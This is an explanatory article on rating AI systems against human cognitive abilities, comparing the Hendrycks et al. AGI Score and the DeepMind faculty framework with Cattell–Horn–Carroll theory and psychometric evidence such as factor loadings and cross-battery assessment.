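# Rating AI systems on human cognitive abilities: tasks, human reference levels, pass marks and graders

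## What does it mean to rate an AI system ability by ability?

In ability-by-ability rating of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the evaluator takes a list of mental abilities that psychologists have distinguished in people, such as reasoning, memory or visual perception, sets the system tasks for each ability, and reports a separate score for each. A rating scheme is a published set of abilities, tasks and rules for doing this, and a rating is the score that one system gets on one ability. Ordinary AI benchmarking is simpler because researchers run a system through one fixed set of questions and report the share it gets right.

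Most of the interest in such schemes comes from the debate over artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. People have since used it for many kinds of highly capable system without agreeing on a test. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. A list of abilities at least gives the two sides of such a dispute something to check.

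### The hierarchy of human abilities

One such list is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It classifies human mental abilities in a hierarchy. The top level is a general factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. The next level consists of broad abilities, which are wide classes of mental performance. Each broad ability divides into narrow abilities, which are specific enough that a psychologist can write a test for one of them.

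Fluid reasoning, for example, is the broad ability to solve problems that habit and schooling haven't prepared someone for. Its narrow abilities include induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and general sequential reasoning (working out what follows from given premises). Working memory capacity is the broad ability to hold information in mind and work on it. One of its narrow abilities is memory span, which a tester can measure by reading out a string of digits and asking the person to repeat it.

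Psychologists arrived at this hierarchy through factor analysis. They give many different tests to a large group of people and measure how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. People who score high on one vocabulary test nearly always score high on another, but vocabulary scores correlate much more weakly with scores on tests of mentally rotating shapes. Factor analysis is a statistical procedure that explains the pattern of correlations with a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, each of which influences scores on a cluster of tests. Because the factors themselves correlate, an analyst can repeat the procedure on them to find broader factors, up to the general one.

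*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes CHC theory as the product of more than a century of such analyses and the most empirically validated model of human cognition, though it also cites published critics of the theory. According to the paper, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one person at a time now follow the theory, openly or implicitly.

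All of this evidence concerns differences between people, and the procedure does not guarantee that a machine's strengths cluster in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this for fluid reasoning, where a person's score predicts their scores on many other tests but the same correlation may not hold for AI systems. A scheme that uses the human list is therefore using a checklist of things people can do. It is still mostly an open question whether the list also describes how an AI system is organised.

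### A scheme that adds up points

*A Definition of AGI* has 33 authors. The first is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the others include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has helped to develop CHC theory. They define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. To make this measurable, they derive ten abilities from the CHC broad abilities and give each a weight of 10%. Each ability is divided into parts worth a few percentage points, which a system earns by succeeding at the tasks for that part. The points add up to an "AGI Score" between 0% and 100%.

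Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities one at a time because a system may complete a complex task by using a strength to compensate for a missing ability, which they call a "capability contortion". Their main example is the context window, the text that a language model can take in at once. Users paste whole codebases or long histories into it because the model can't store what it learned yesterday. This may work for a task that takes an afternoon, but in the researchers' view it fails when the relevant experience spans days or weeks. A test that mixes memory within the context window with long-term memory would hide this gap.

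The authors rated two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

| Ability (10 points each) | Parts and their maximum points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
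| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Textual 2, auditory 2, visual 4, cross-modal 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associative 4, meaningful 3, verbatim 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucination 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
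| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, phonetic coding, rhythm, musical judgment (1 each) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten short tests (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

(Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact.)

The scores for individual abilities carry more information than the totals. GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4 overall, and ten of those points come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version rated couldn't take in images or sound. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, but it was able to take the test and didn't earn the point. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the rating scheme, and Laura Hiscott suspect that GPT-5 lost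 points for induction because of weak perception more than weak reasoning. They report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual puzzle test when they get the puzzles as text descriptions.

Each part also has a maximum score, so ability beyond that level earns no extra points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get the full 2 points for textual working memory, although GPT-5 handles far longer texts; that improvement counts towards reading comprehension instead. The cap prevents a model with an encyclopaedic memory for facts from using it to make up for poor hearing, but the total can still hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could reach 90% while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limits its usefulness. They recommend reporting the whole profile beside the total.

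The AGI Score is a weighted sum of ability ratings, so it is not a machine version of the general factor, which psychologists estimate from correlations across many people. Its authors chose the weights, and they call their equal weighting one of many possible configurations. Someone who thought reasoning twice as important as speed could keep every rating in the table and publish a different total.

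The ratings are also too old to be a good guide to the systems of late 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a copy of the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues from 19 August 2026 lists only GPT-4, at 27%, and GPT-5, at 57%. The group may have rated later models elsewhere. In an undated note to a reposted copy of the essay by Khoja and Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the "latest batch of models" had made him more confident in his forecast of a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028. He gave no scores for those models.

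### A scheme that compares systems with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their framework in March 2026. They draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and their list of ten "faculties" overlaps only partly with the other list. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks. Speed is not one of the ten, although it makes up a tenth of the AGI Score. The group wants evaluators to measure speed alongside every faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

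Their protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally with private questions that it can't have met in training.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people (adults with at least an upper secondary education).
3. For each faculty they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and so place it in the human distribution.

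The result is a profile of ten positions, one for each faculty, with no overall score. A system that did better than 70% of people on the reasoning tasks would be at the 70th percentile for reasoning. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, but the researchers would still want further scrutiny before concluding much from that.

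All the profiles they print are of hypothetical systems. Many of the tests don't exist yet, and they find large gaps in those for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In the public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to fill these gaps through a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

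Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The second criticism seems fair, and the arithmetic example below supports it. But Hendrycks and colleagues have rated two real systems, while the DeepMind paper rates none.

### The decisions behind a rating

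The two groups disagree about a good deal, but anyone who wants to rate an ability has to settle the same matters:

1. Ability: what the name covers and what it leaves out.
2. Indicator task: the task whose result will count as evidence of the ability.
3. Human reference level: the group of people, and the point in their range of scores, with which to compare the system.
4. Pass mark: the score that earns credit, if the scheme uses one.
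5. Permitted aids: whether the system may use a search engine, a calculator, stored notes or other software.
6. Grading: who or what decides that an answer is right.
7. Rating: how the graded answers turn into the published figure.

Arithmetic is one of the simplest cases in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. It is the ability to manipulate numbers using the four basic operations, and it carries 2 of the 10 points for mathematics. One point is for rudimentary skill, such as dividing 15,267 by 721, and the other is for basic word problems. The indicator task is GSM8K, a public collection of school-level word problems. In one, Janet starts with 22 green and 10 yellow pens, then buys 6 bags of 9 blue pens and 2 bags of 6 red pens, and the system must find how many pens she has (98).

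The evaluator gives the problems as text and disables all tools, including calculators and code execution. The pass mark is a score above 95%, which is "sufficient" for both points, subject to checks for memorization and robustness. Grading the answers is easy because each problem has one correct number, but the checks take more judgment. Elsewhere, the paper advises evaluators to rephrase questions or try similar new ones, in case a developer trained the model on the test. It sets no limit on how far the score may fall before the system loses the points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received 2 out of 2.

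Even this rule leaves some questions open. The human reference level is presumably the well-educated adult of the general definition, but the arithmetic entry doesn't give such adults' scores on GSM8K, whereas the entries for deduction and theory of mind do give human scores on their tests. Because the rule calls the pass mark only "sufficient", an evaluator could still use other evidence to award the points to a system that scores 93%. A system can also earn the point for five-digit calculation by solving word problems like Janet's, which need only small sums.

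Under the protocol of Burnell and colleagues, an evaluator using the same kind of word problem would keep the questions private, give them to several hundred or several thousand adults with the same instructions and aids as the system, and report the share of adults the system outscored. The evaluator would not have to defend 95% as the right pass mark, but the test would cost far more and the result would depend on who was in the sample.

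### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge test scores by their reliability and validity, and AI ratings can be judged the same way. Reliability is how consistent a rating stays when an evaluator swaps the test, run or grader for an equivalent one. Suppose an evaluator runs the same model on GSM8K twice, and it scores 96% and then 94%. The model has passed once and failed once, though its ability hasn't changed. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of one task can produce wildly different results, especially when the task has many steps.

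Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a rating as a measure of the ability it names. It belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. A high GSM8K score from a model that has never seen the questions is good evidence that the model can solve school word problems. It is weaker evidence about long division, and weaker still about mathematical ability as a whole. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues also test algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

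A rating can be reliable without being valid. A model that had memorized the GSM8K answers would score near 100% on every run, whoever did the grading, but the score would measure recall of the answers. The memorization check is meant to detect this, and the DeepMind group wants private questions for the same reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their scheme as a collection of task specifications, "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". They expect different people to publish different estimates of the AGI Score, and leave readers to decide whether a given grader's judgment is reasonable. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, ask for every score to include an uncertainty estimate that reflects the quality of the tasks, how well they isolate the faculty, and the variation between runs. The published ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-5 have no uncertainty estimates, so a reader can't tell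 from the table whether a one-point difference, such as GPT-5's 9 against GPT-4's 8 for general knowledge, would appear again in a second round of testing.

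## How do psychologists decide which test measures which ability?

Intelligence tests for children contain word problems much like those in GSM8K. In the Arithmetic subtest of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), the child solves them without pencil or paper. *Beyond Individual Tests* (Caemmerer, Scudder and colleagues, 2024) classifies this subtest under working memory, though a newcomer would probably choose mathematics. The paper also allows it to count towards fluid reasoning and processing speed.

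Psychologists use both statistics and task analysis to decide which ability a subtest measures. They check statistically whether people who do well on the subtest also do well on other tests of the supposed ability, and specialists analyze what a person has to do to get the items right. According to *A comparison of confirmatory factor analysis and task analysis of fluid intelligence*, a thesis on reasoning subtests, psychologists have generally used the statistics to identify the broad ability and the task analysis to identify the narrow one. In the label "fluid reasoning, induction", for example, "fluid reasoning" usually comes from the statistics and "induction" from the task analysis.

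### Testing the same people on several batteries

A battery is a published set of subtests, such as the WISC, that a psychologist gives to one person at a time. *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling* points out that most batteries contain only two or three measures of any one broad ability. This makes it hard to learn much from a single battery. If two visual subtests correlate, the cause may be a broad visual ability, or the publisher may just have written both with similar pictures and instructions.

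In a joint factor analysis, researchers give subtests from different batteries to the same people and analyse all the scores together. If visual subtests from different publishers load on the same factor, similarities in how the tests were designed are a much less likely explanation than if both came from one publisher.

The main output is a table of factor loadings. A loading is a number, normally between −1 and 1, that describes how strongly scores on a test go up and down with a factor. In one common model, each person's score is a sum:

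score = (a × general factor) + (b × broad factor) + remainder

Here a and b are the test's loadings, and the remainder is everything specific to the test, including chance. If the score and the factors are in standard units and the factors are uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of the variance in people's scores associated with that factor.

McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, reports such an analysis of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. All the tests come from one family, the third edition of the Woodcock–Johnson (WJ III), so this isn't a joint analysis, but the loadings read the same way:

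| Test | Ability it is supposed to measure | Broad-factor loadings that McGrew discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Picture Vocabulary | Acquired knowledge | Acquired knowledge .65 |
| Pair Cancellation | Processing speed | Processing speed .79 |
| Concept Formation | Fluid reasoning (induction) | Fluid reasoning .54 |
| Analysis–Synthesis | Fluid reasoning (deduction) | Fluid reasoning .18, quantitative knowledge .20 |
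| Number Series | Fluid reasoning (with numbers) | Quantitative knowledge .39 |
| Understanding Directions | Working memory | Fluid reasoning .40 |
| Picture Recognition | Visual processing | Learning and long-term memory .23 |

The first three rows show the kind of result a test author hopes for. The .54 for Concept Formation means that the fluid reasoning factor accounts for about 29% of the differences between people's scores on this test. Analysis–Synthesis is supposed to test deduction, but fluid reasoning accounts for only about 3% of the differences in scores and quantitative knowledge for 4%. McGrew thinks this makes sense because the test is built as a miniature system of mathematical logic. He did not expect the result for Understanding Directions and says it needs further study.

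Every test also loads on the general factor. These loadings range from .25 to .86, and about three quarters are .50 or higher, so for many tests the general factor accounts for more of the differences between people's scores than the ability the test is meant to measure does.

Joint analyses are most informative when the batteries come from different theories. The Cognitive Assessment System grew out of Alexander Luria's neuropsychology, and earlier research had raised doubts about what it measured. *What does the cognitive assessment system (CAS) measure* (Keith and colleagues, 2001) therefore analysed it together with the WJ III. The general factors of the two batteries correlated at .98, statistically indistinguishable from a perfect correlation.

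Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, made similar comparisons with five samples of children who had each taken at least two batteries. They also asked whether broad factors with the same name matched. For this they took out what each broad factor shares with the general factor, since otherwise the general factor alone would make almost everything correlate. These are the results from four of the samples (DAS stands for the Differential Ability Scales and KABC for the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children):

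| Batteries (number of children) | Acquired knowledge | Visual processing | Short-term memory | Processing speed | General factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS-II and WISC-IV (200) | .81 | .94 | – | .90 | .97 |
| WISC-III and WJ III (150) | – | .34 | .84 | .97 | .95 |
| DAS and WJ III (135) | – | about zero | – | – | 1.00 |
| KABC-II and WISC-III (116) | .94 | .94 | .85 | – | .89 |

(A dash means that the final model had no such correlation. "About zero" means that the estimate was not statistically different from zero.)

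Most of the numbers are high. For example, different batteries measure nearly the same processing speed ability. Visual processing is the exception, and both failures involve the WJ III, which had only two visual subtests in this study, Spatial Relations and Picture Recognition. Picture Recognition loads on a memory factor in McGrew's analysis, so a likely explanation is that the two subtests share little besides the general factor.

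There is reason for caution about the high correlations too. For the first pair of batteries, the initial estimate for visual processing was slightly above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Floyd and colleagues got it below 1 by allowing two subtests, one from each battery, to correlate for reasons other than visual ability, since they had similar designs and ways of responding. This adjustment is reasonable, but with samples of 100 to 200 children the estimates depend a good deal on such choices.

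Larger joint analyses are difficult because children won't sit through six intelligence tests. Caemmerer and colleagues therefore combined data on 3,927 young people aged 6 to 18 from seven samples, in which nearly everyone had taken just two tests. For example, some children took the KABC-II and the WISC-V, while others took the WISC-IV and the DAS-II. Tests shared between samples linked the batteries, so the researchers could estimate all the relations between them at once from the incomplete data. The group had earlier used this method to check the CHC labels of 66 subtests, and McGrew reports that the data supported all but one of the labels.

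This is the broadest evidence of its kind in the literature covered here, but parts of it rest on little data. Only 89 of the children took the WJ III, and none of the seven samples combined the WJ III with the DAS-II. The procedure therefore uses other tests to infer how subtests from those two batteries relate. This requires assuming that the model is correct and that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been.

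### What specialists add

Factor analysis rarely identifies the narrow abilities. To find a factor for visual memory, for example, researchers would need several visual memory tests, but a battery with two or three visual subtests may include only one that tests memory. Psychologists use expert judgment instead. In expert-consensus classification, several specialists each study a subtest's materials and instructions, compare them with the definitions of the narrow abilities, and pick the definition that best fits what the test-taker must do. The organisers then count how many specialists picked the same definition.

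The specialists can't rely on a subtest's name to tell them what it measures. McGrew lists the WJ III test called Planning as a hypothesised measure of spatial scanning, a narrow visual ability. In the AGI Score, planning and spatial scanning earn separate points under different abilities, so someone who chose tasks by their titles could easily put this test under the wrong ability.

Timed naming tests are harder to classify. Caemmerer and colleagues put the DAS-II subtest Rapid Naming under processing speed. McGrew says that psychologists now interpret a similar WJ III test, Rapid Picture Naming, as a measure of how easily people retrieve names from memory. In his analysis the test still loads .43 on the main speed factor, but there was no separate retrieval factor for it to load on instead. Both interpretations are sensible, because naming pictures quickly requires both speed and finding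 the words. Inspecting the task doesn't show which of the two explains why some people score higher than others.

Sometimes there is hardly any consensus. Caemmerer and colleagues chose general sequential reasoning as the narrow label for Picture Arrangement, a WISC-III subtest in which the child puts pictures in order to tell a story, but noted that this label was their own opinion.

Agreement among many specialists would make a label more trustworthy, but less so than the same number of independent observations would, because the specialists learned from the same handbooks and work from the same definitions, so they may share a mistake. They can establish that a task plausibly calls for a certain ability, but it takes statistical analysis to test whether people's scores actually vary because of that ability. The two methods can give different answers, as they did for the WISC's Arithmetic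 subtest. Floyd and colleagues first modelled it as a short-term memory test, which makes sense because the child must keep the problem in mind. When they also let it load on fluid reasoning, that loading was stronger than the one on short-term memory.

Researchers still label tests by both broad and narrow ability. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis that draws on the manuals of published test batteries, sorts each cognitive subtest at both levels, then focuses its analysis on the broad abilities.

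### Why one subtest isn't enough

Cross-battery assessment uses both kinds of evidence. A psychologist combines subtests from different batteries to cover abilities that a single battery measures poorly. McGrew credits the basic idea to Richard Woodcock, an author of the Woodcock–Johnson tests, and says that Dawn Flanagan and colleagues later popularised the method. Its best-known rule is that each broad ability must be measured with at least two subtests that cover different narrow abilities.

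The first half of the rule follows from the equation above. One subtest score mixes the general factor, the broad ability and a remainder, and the psychologist can't tell from the score how much of each it contains. A child may do badly on Concept Formation because of weak reasoning or because the instructions were confusing. A second reasoning test with different materials helps, since a low score on both is harder to attribute to the peculiarities of either. Floyd and colleagues ran into the same limit with the sample that took the WISC-III and the WJ III. They could not model acquired knowledge as a factor on the WJ III side because the data included only one WJ III subtest for it.

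The second half prevents a psychologist from measuring one narrow ability several times and giving the result a broad name. The KABC-II has four subtests for learning and long-term memory: Atlantis, Rebus, and a delayed version of each. In Atlantis the child learns made-up names for sea creatures, and in Rebus the child learns which word goes with which drawing. Caemmerer and colleagues classify all four as associative memory, the ability to learn that two things belong together. A child who struggles to form such pairs could do badly on all four subtests and still be good at recalling a list of objects. A psychologist can check this by adding the DAS-II subtest that tests recall of objects.

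Following the rule does not guarantee a good measure. The WJ III's two visual subtests follow it, since Spatial Relations is classified as visualization and Picture Recognition as visual memory, yet their visual factor barely matched the visual factors of other batteries. The rule ensures that a score covers more than one narrow ability, but someone still has to check that the two abilities belong together.

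### How many abilities can a battery separate?

*CHC Broad & Narrow Abilities Measured* (Alfonso, Zinkiewicz and Flanagan, 2022) counts 17 broad and more than 80 narrow abilities in recent versions of CHC theory, and reports that 13 broad and 48 narrow ones appear frequently on tests. Critics object that scores on a test battery often separate into fewer abilities than its labels suggest.

Under the usual classification of WISC-V subtests, Block Design and Visual Puzzles measure visual processing, while Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights measure fluid reasoning. But *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups* reports a four-factor solution for 14- to 16-year-olds in which all four subtests load on a single factor. Matrix Reasoning also loads on the working memory factor. This analysis doesn't support reporting separate visual and reasoning scores for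 this age group.

Fluid reasoning is also often hard to distinguish from the general factor. In Caemmerer and colleagues' data, the fluid reasoning factor loads .99 on the general factor and has no statistically detectable variance of its own. Floyd and colleagues found the same in several of their batteries. In McGrew's WJ III data, however, fluid reasoning loads only .83, lower than acquired knowledge at .89. The choice of tests may explain the difference, since McGrew's fluid reasoning factor is measured partly by Understanding Directions. Either way, the evidence that fluid reasoning is a separate ability is weaker than its inclusion on every list suggests.

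The theory's founders also disagreed about the general factor. John Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information, though he admitted it could be a mathematical artifact. John Horn thought it was only a statistical abstraction. Raymond Cattell preferred several general capacities. According to McGrew, Woodcock negotiated the joint name in 1999 for practical reasons, while teams with overlapping members were preparing two intelligence tests for the same publisher. Horn and Carroll were soon unhappy that the name implied an agreement they had never made. McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

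Because of that history, critics also call the evidence for the theory circular. They say that test authors designed successive editions of the Woodcock–Johnson around the theory and then used scores from those editions to confirm it. McGrew, who has worked on the Woodcock–Johnson himself, accepts the gist of this criticism for the early years but calls it "moot" today, because many other researchers now work with the theory. His best evidence is the six-battery study that supported 65 of 66 labels. It is a much better answer to the critics than his own 46-test analysis, which uses Woodcock–Johnson scores again.

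Still, the six-battery study was a confirmatory analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which subtests belong to which factor and then check how well the data fit. A good fit shows that the labels are compatible with the scores, but a simpler set of labels might fit nearly as well. The French study was exploratory, meaning that the researchers let the correlations determine which tests go together. That doesn't settle the matter in the critics' favour, because Carroll's analysis of the 46 WJ III tests was also exploratory and produced nine broad factors plus a general one.

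Much of the disagreement is probably due to the number of subtests. According to Floyd and colleagues, developers typically choose no more than about ten tasks to measure their target abilities because children tire. Ten subtests can't show nine separate factors, even if those factors exist, but 46 might. A person can therefore accept most of the CHC list and still doubt that a particular battery measures six of those abilities separately.

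Even with 46 tests, the number of broad factors depends on the model. When McGrew followed up Carroll's analysis with a confirmatory one, he got ten, because processing speed split into a cognitive and an academic part. The split didn't hold up in two alternative models of the same data, and he merged the parts again. He describes Carroll's practice of factor analysis as a blend of art and science.

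### Evidence about people

Both kinds of evidence depend on the test-takers being human. A loading describes a group, so a single adolescent doesn't have one. The .54 for Concept Formation reflects how scores on it vary across 1,618 adolescents. The method also relies on the positive correlations between people's scores on different tests, which Kyllonen, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes as universal. To produce loadings for machines, researchers would need scores from many different AI systems.

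The specialists can say that Atlantis calls for associative memory because they know roughly how a child learns the name of a sea creature, both from research on people and from having learned names themselves. If an AI system gave the same answers, they would have to find out how it arrived at them before applying the same label. Carroll was careful about inferring mental processes from test scores even with people. He thought that two tests whose scores don't correlate probably involve different processes, but he was much more reluctant to conclude from a correlation that the processes were the same.

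## How do the rating schemes choose tasks for each ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues took most of their list of abilities from CHC theory. Their appendices divide the ten abilities into parts, define each part, give example questions, and usually note that the part is "highly related" to a named CHC ability. The notes give no arguments for these links, and the paper reports neither a factor analysis of the tasks nor a vote among specialists. McGrew, a coauthor, is a leading expert on the theory, so the links are probably informed judgments, but a reader can't tell whether another specialist would have made the same ones.

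These are eleven of the entries:

| Narrow CHC ability in the note | Human test that the authors name | What the AI system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General science information | Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US pupils take after university-level courses at school | Answer questions in physics, chemistry or biology |
| Writing ability | The writing section of the GRE, a US admissions exam for graduate school | Write an essay, for example on remote work |
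| General sequential reasoning | None | Solve multiple-choice logic puzzles |
| Induction | Raven's Progressive Matrices | Complete a pattern, given as a picture or in words |
| Memory span | None | Repeat a short list, such as "Dog, 7, Apple, 3, Chair" |
| Working memory capacity | Dual n-back | Follow a stream of images and a stream of sounds, and report when an item matches the one two steps earlier |
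| Associative memory | None | Learn the names of cartoon aliens and recall them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences |
| Naming facility | Stroop task | Name the objects in a slideshow as fast as possible |
| Figural fluency | Design Fluency, from the Delis–Kaplan battery | Draw as many designs as possible in 60 seconds by joining dots with four straight lines |
| Imagery | None | Generate a picture, such as a horse with eight legs |
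| Phonetic coding | None | Say "glint" without the "l" |

The middle column matters because factor loadings exist only for tests that people have taken. Psychologists have decades of human scores on Raven's matrices. The alien names task looks a lot like Atlantis, the subtest in which children learn the names of sea creatures, but the authors don't cite Atlantis, and their task uses a different delay and different material. Nobody knows what the new version's factor loadings would be, even in people. Giving the new tasks and some standard subtests to the same few hundred adults would be a fairly easy way to find out, but the authors report no such study.

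Using a named human test doesn't guarantee a close match either. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they slow down when the word names a different colour. Hendrycks and colleagues require this slowdown, called the Stroop effect, to be under 90 milliseconds for the naming facility point. A system that took five seconds over every word would have no Stroop effect and would meet this requirement, even though it would be far too slow for the slideshow.

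Some tasks have surprising ability labels. Psychologists usually count visualization, which includes imagining how a shape looks when turned, as part of visual processing. The paper attaches this label to an image-editing task under working memory. Its puzzles about rotating and folding shapes do come under visual processing, but the note there names three other abilities, including length estimation. The labels don't affect a system's score, because points are awarded for the tasks, but this labelling makes it harder to use the human research on visualization to interpret the score.

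### Where the scheme departs from CHC theory

Parts worth 22 of the 100 points lack a note naming a narrow CHC ability. The largest are visual perception and avoiding hallucination, worth 4 points each, and the quality of the system's voice, worth 3. The rest are history, theory of mind, planning, adaptation, recall of designs and four of the working memory tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues put theory of mind and planning under on-the-spot reasoning. They explain that their scheme has no separate ability for social intelligence because it spreads interpersonal skills, such as empathy (under common sense) and reading facial expressions (under image captioning), over several abilities. They don't explain why they put planning under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues put planning under executive functions and theory of mind under social cognition. The choice makes little difference to GPT-5's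 reasoning score, which is 7 of 10 points (70%) overall and 4 of 6 (67%) on deduction and induction alone, the two parts with a CHC note.

Hallucination makes up 4 of the 10 points for long-term memory retrieval, which the paper links to "retrieval fluency" in CHC theory, the ability to produce ideas and words quickly. The paper treats a hallucination as imprecise access to stored knowledge. This makes sense if a model gives the wrong date for a battle when the right date was in its training data, but it fits some of the paper's own examples less well. One question asks for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened, so the system has nothing to retrieve and has to notice the false premise.

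GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for hallucination, which gives it two fifths of the points for retrieval. If hallucination were scored under a different ability, the same answers would earn two thirds of the retrieval points. In the taxonomy of Burnell and colleagues, a system that answers when it doesn't know would probably lose marks for metacognition, which covers knowing what you know and judging how likely an answer is to be right.

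Hendrycks and colleagues use image generation to test imagery, which in CHC theory is the ability to form pictures in the mind. A tester can't see those pictures, so they call the generated image a measurable proxy for imagination. They concede that generating an image is a direct computation for an AI system, whereas people imagine simple pictures and often need tools to express complicated ones. They include the task anyway because they think turning abstract ideas into new visual information is a critical part of general intelligence "in the modern era".

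Image generation seems a weak proxy for visual thinking. The three points are for producing simple images, complicated images and short videos, and a system could earn them all without being able to use a picture to think. A model that reasons well about shapes but only outputs text would earn none. Burnell and colleagues list native image generation among the things AI systems can do and humans can't. They list inner thoughts, including images, separately and say that these may be impossible to evaluate.

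CHC theory distinguishes processing speed, reaction and decision speed, and psychomotor speed, which is the speed of bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues combine all three into one ability without explaining why, and they test movement by having the system move a virtual mouse. Because every ability in the scheme has the same weight, a slow system would lose a much larger share of the total if the three were separate.

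Voice has no counterpart in the notes. To earn its three points, a system must sound natural and hold a conversation without long delays or interruptions. That's reasonable to want from an AI system, but it tests speaking, whereas auditory processing is defined mainly by what someone can do with sounds they hear. GPT-5 got 2 of its 6 points for auditory processing from Voice.

### Task descriptions and fixed tests

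Hendrycks and colleagues rely on task specifications, which describe what a system must be able to do. They use datasets, which are fixed collections of questions with answers, only to elaborate on some of the specifications. Their example questions are illustrative, so a system could answer all of them without having mastered the task. Testers may use the best tests available at the time. For about half of the 100 points, the appendices name no dataset or exam with a score to reach.

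The main advantage of a specification over a fixed dataset is that it stays usable for longer. The current affairs entry, for instance, includes the questions of who the president of the United States is and whether Microsoft's market value exceeds five trillion dollars. A dataset with the 2025 answers would soon be wrong, but testers could still use the specification, which is knowledge of recent significant events. They can also keep the specification and replace the dataset if a developer trains a model on a public one. The paper also argues that automatic tests usually cover too little of what they are supposed to measure.

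They write that they usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they do so for theory of mind and planning. For arithmetic, algebra, geometry, deduction and all the AP subjects, however, they call the required score "sufficient", subject to checks for memorization and robustness. Ratings in those subjects therefore depend mostly on a fixed test, and they will stay reliable only as long as the checks work.

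The drawback is that there is no fixed set of questions. To earn the spatial scanning point, a system must find paths through mazes, count the people in a picture, connect dots, analyse routes on a map and show "similar miscellaneous skills". If a second team tests a new model with more crowded pictures than GPT-5 was given, and the model fails, the team can't tell whether the model is worse or the pictures are harder. The published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are easier to compare because one group produced both, presumably with much the same questions. If another group published a score of 70% next year, it would be hard to tell how much of the 13-point gain over GPT-5 came from the model and how much from different questions.

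A specification works well for defining a goal that may be years away, but it is a poor way to measure change from one year to the next. Evaluators could largely fix this while keeping the specification if they published the questions used for each rating, at least once those no longer need to be private, and ran an older model on the new questions for comparison.

### Five requirements for a task

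Burnell and colleagues start from cognitive science as a whole, using experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients as well as test scores. This evidence can separate abilities that factor analysis would group together. For example, they distinguish low-level perception, such as detecting contrast, from high-level perception, such as recognizing an object, partly because research on disorders of object recognition suggests that people can lose one kind while keeping the other. The two can be separate abilities even if healthy people who are good at one are nearly always good at the other.

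They classify abilities by what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. So they measure how much information a system can keep, for how long and how accurately, rather than dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores, which may be unique to the human brain. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, give working memory and long-term storage 10 points each.

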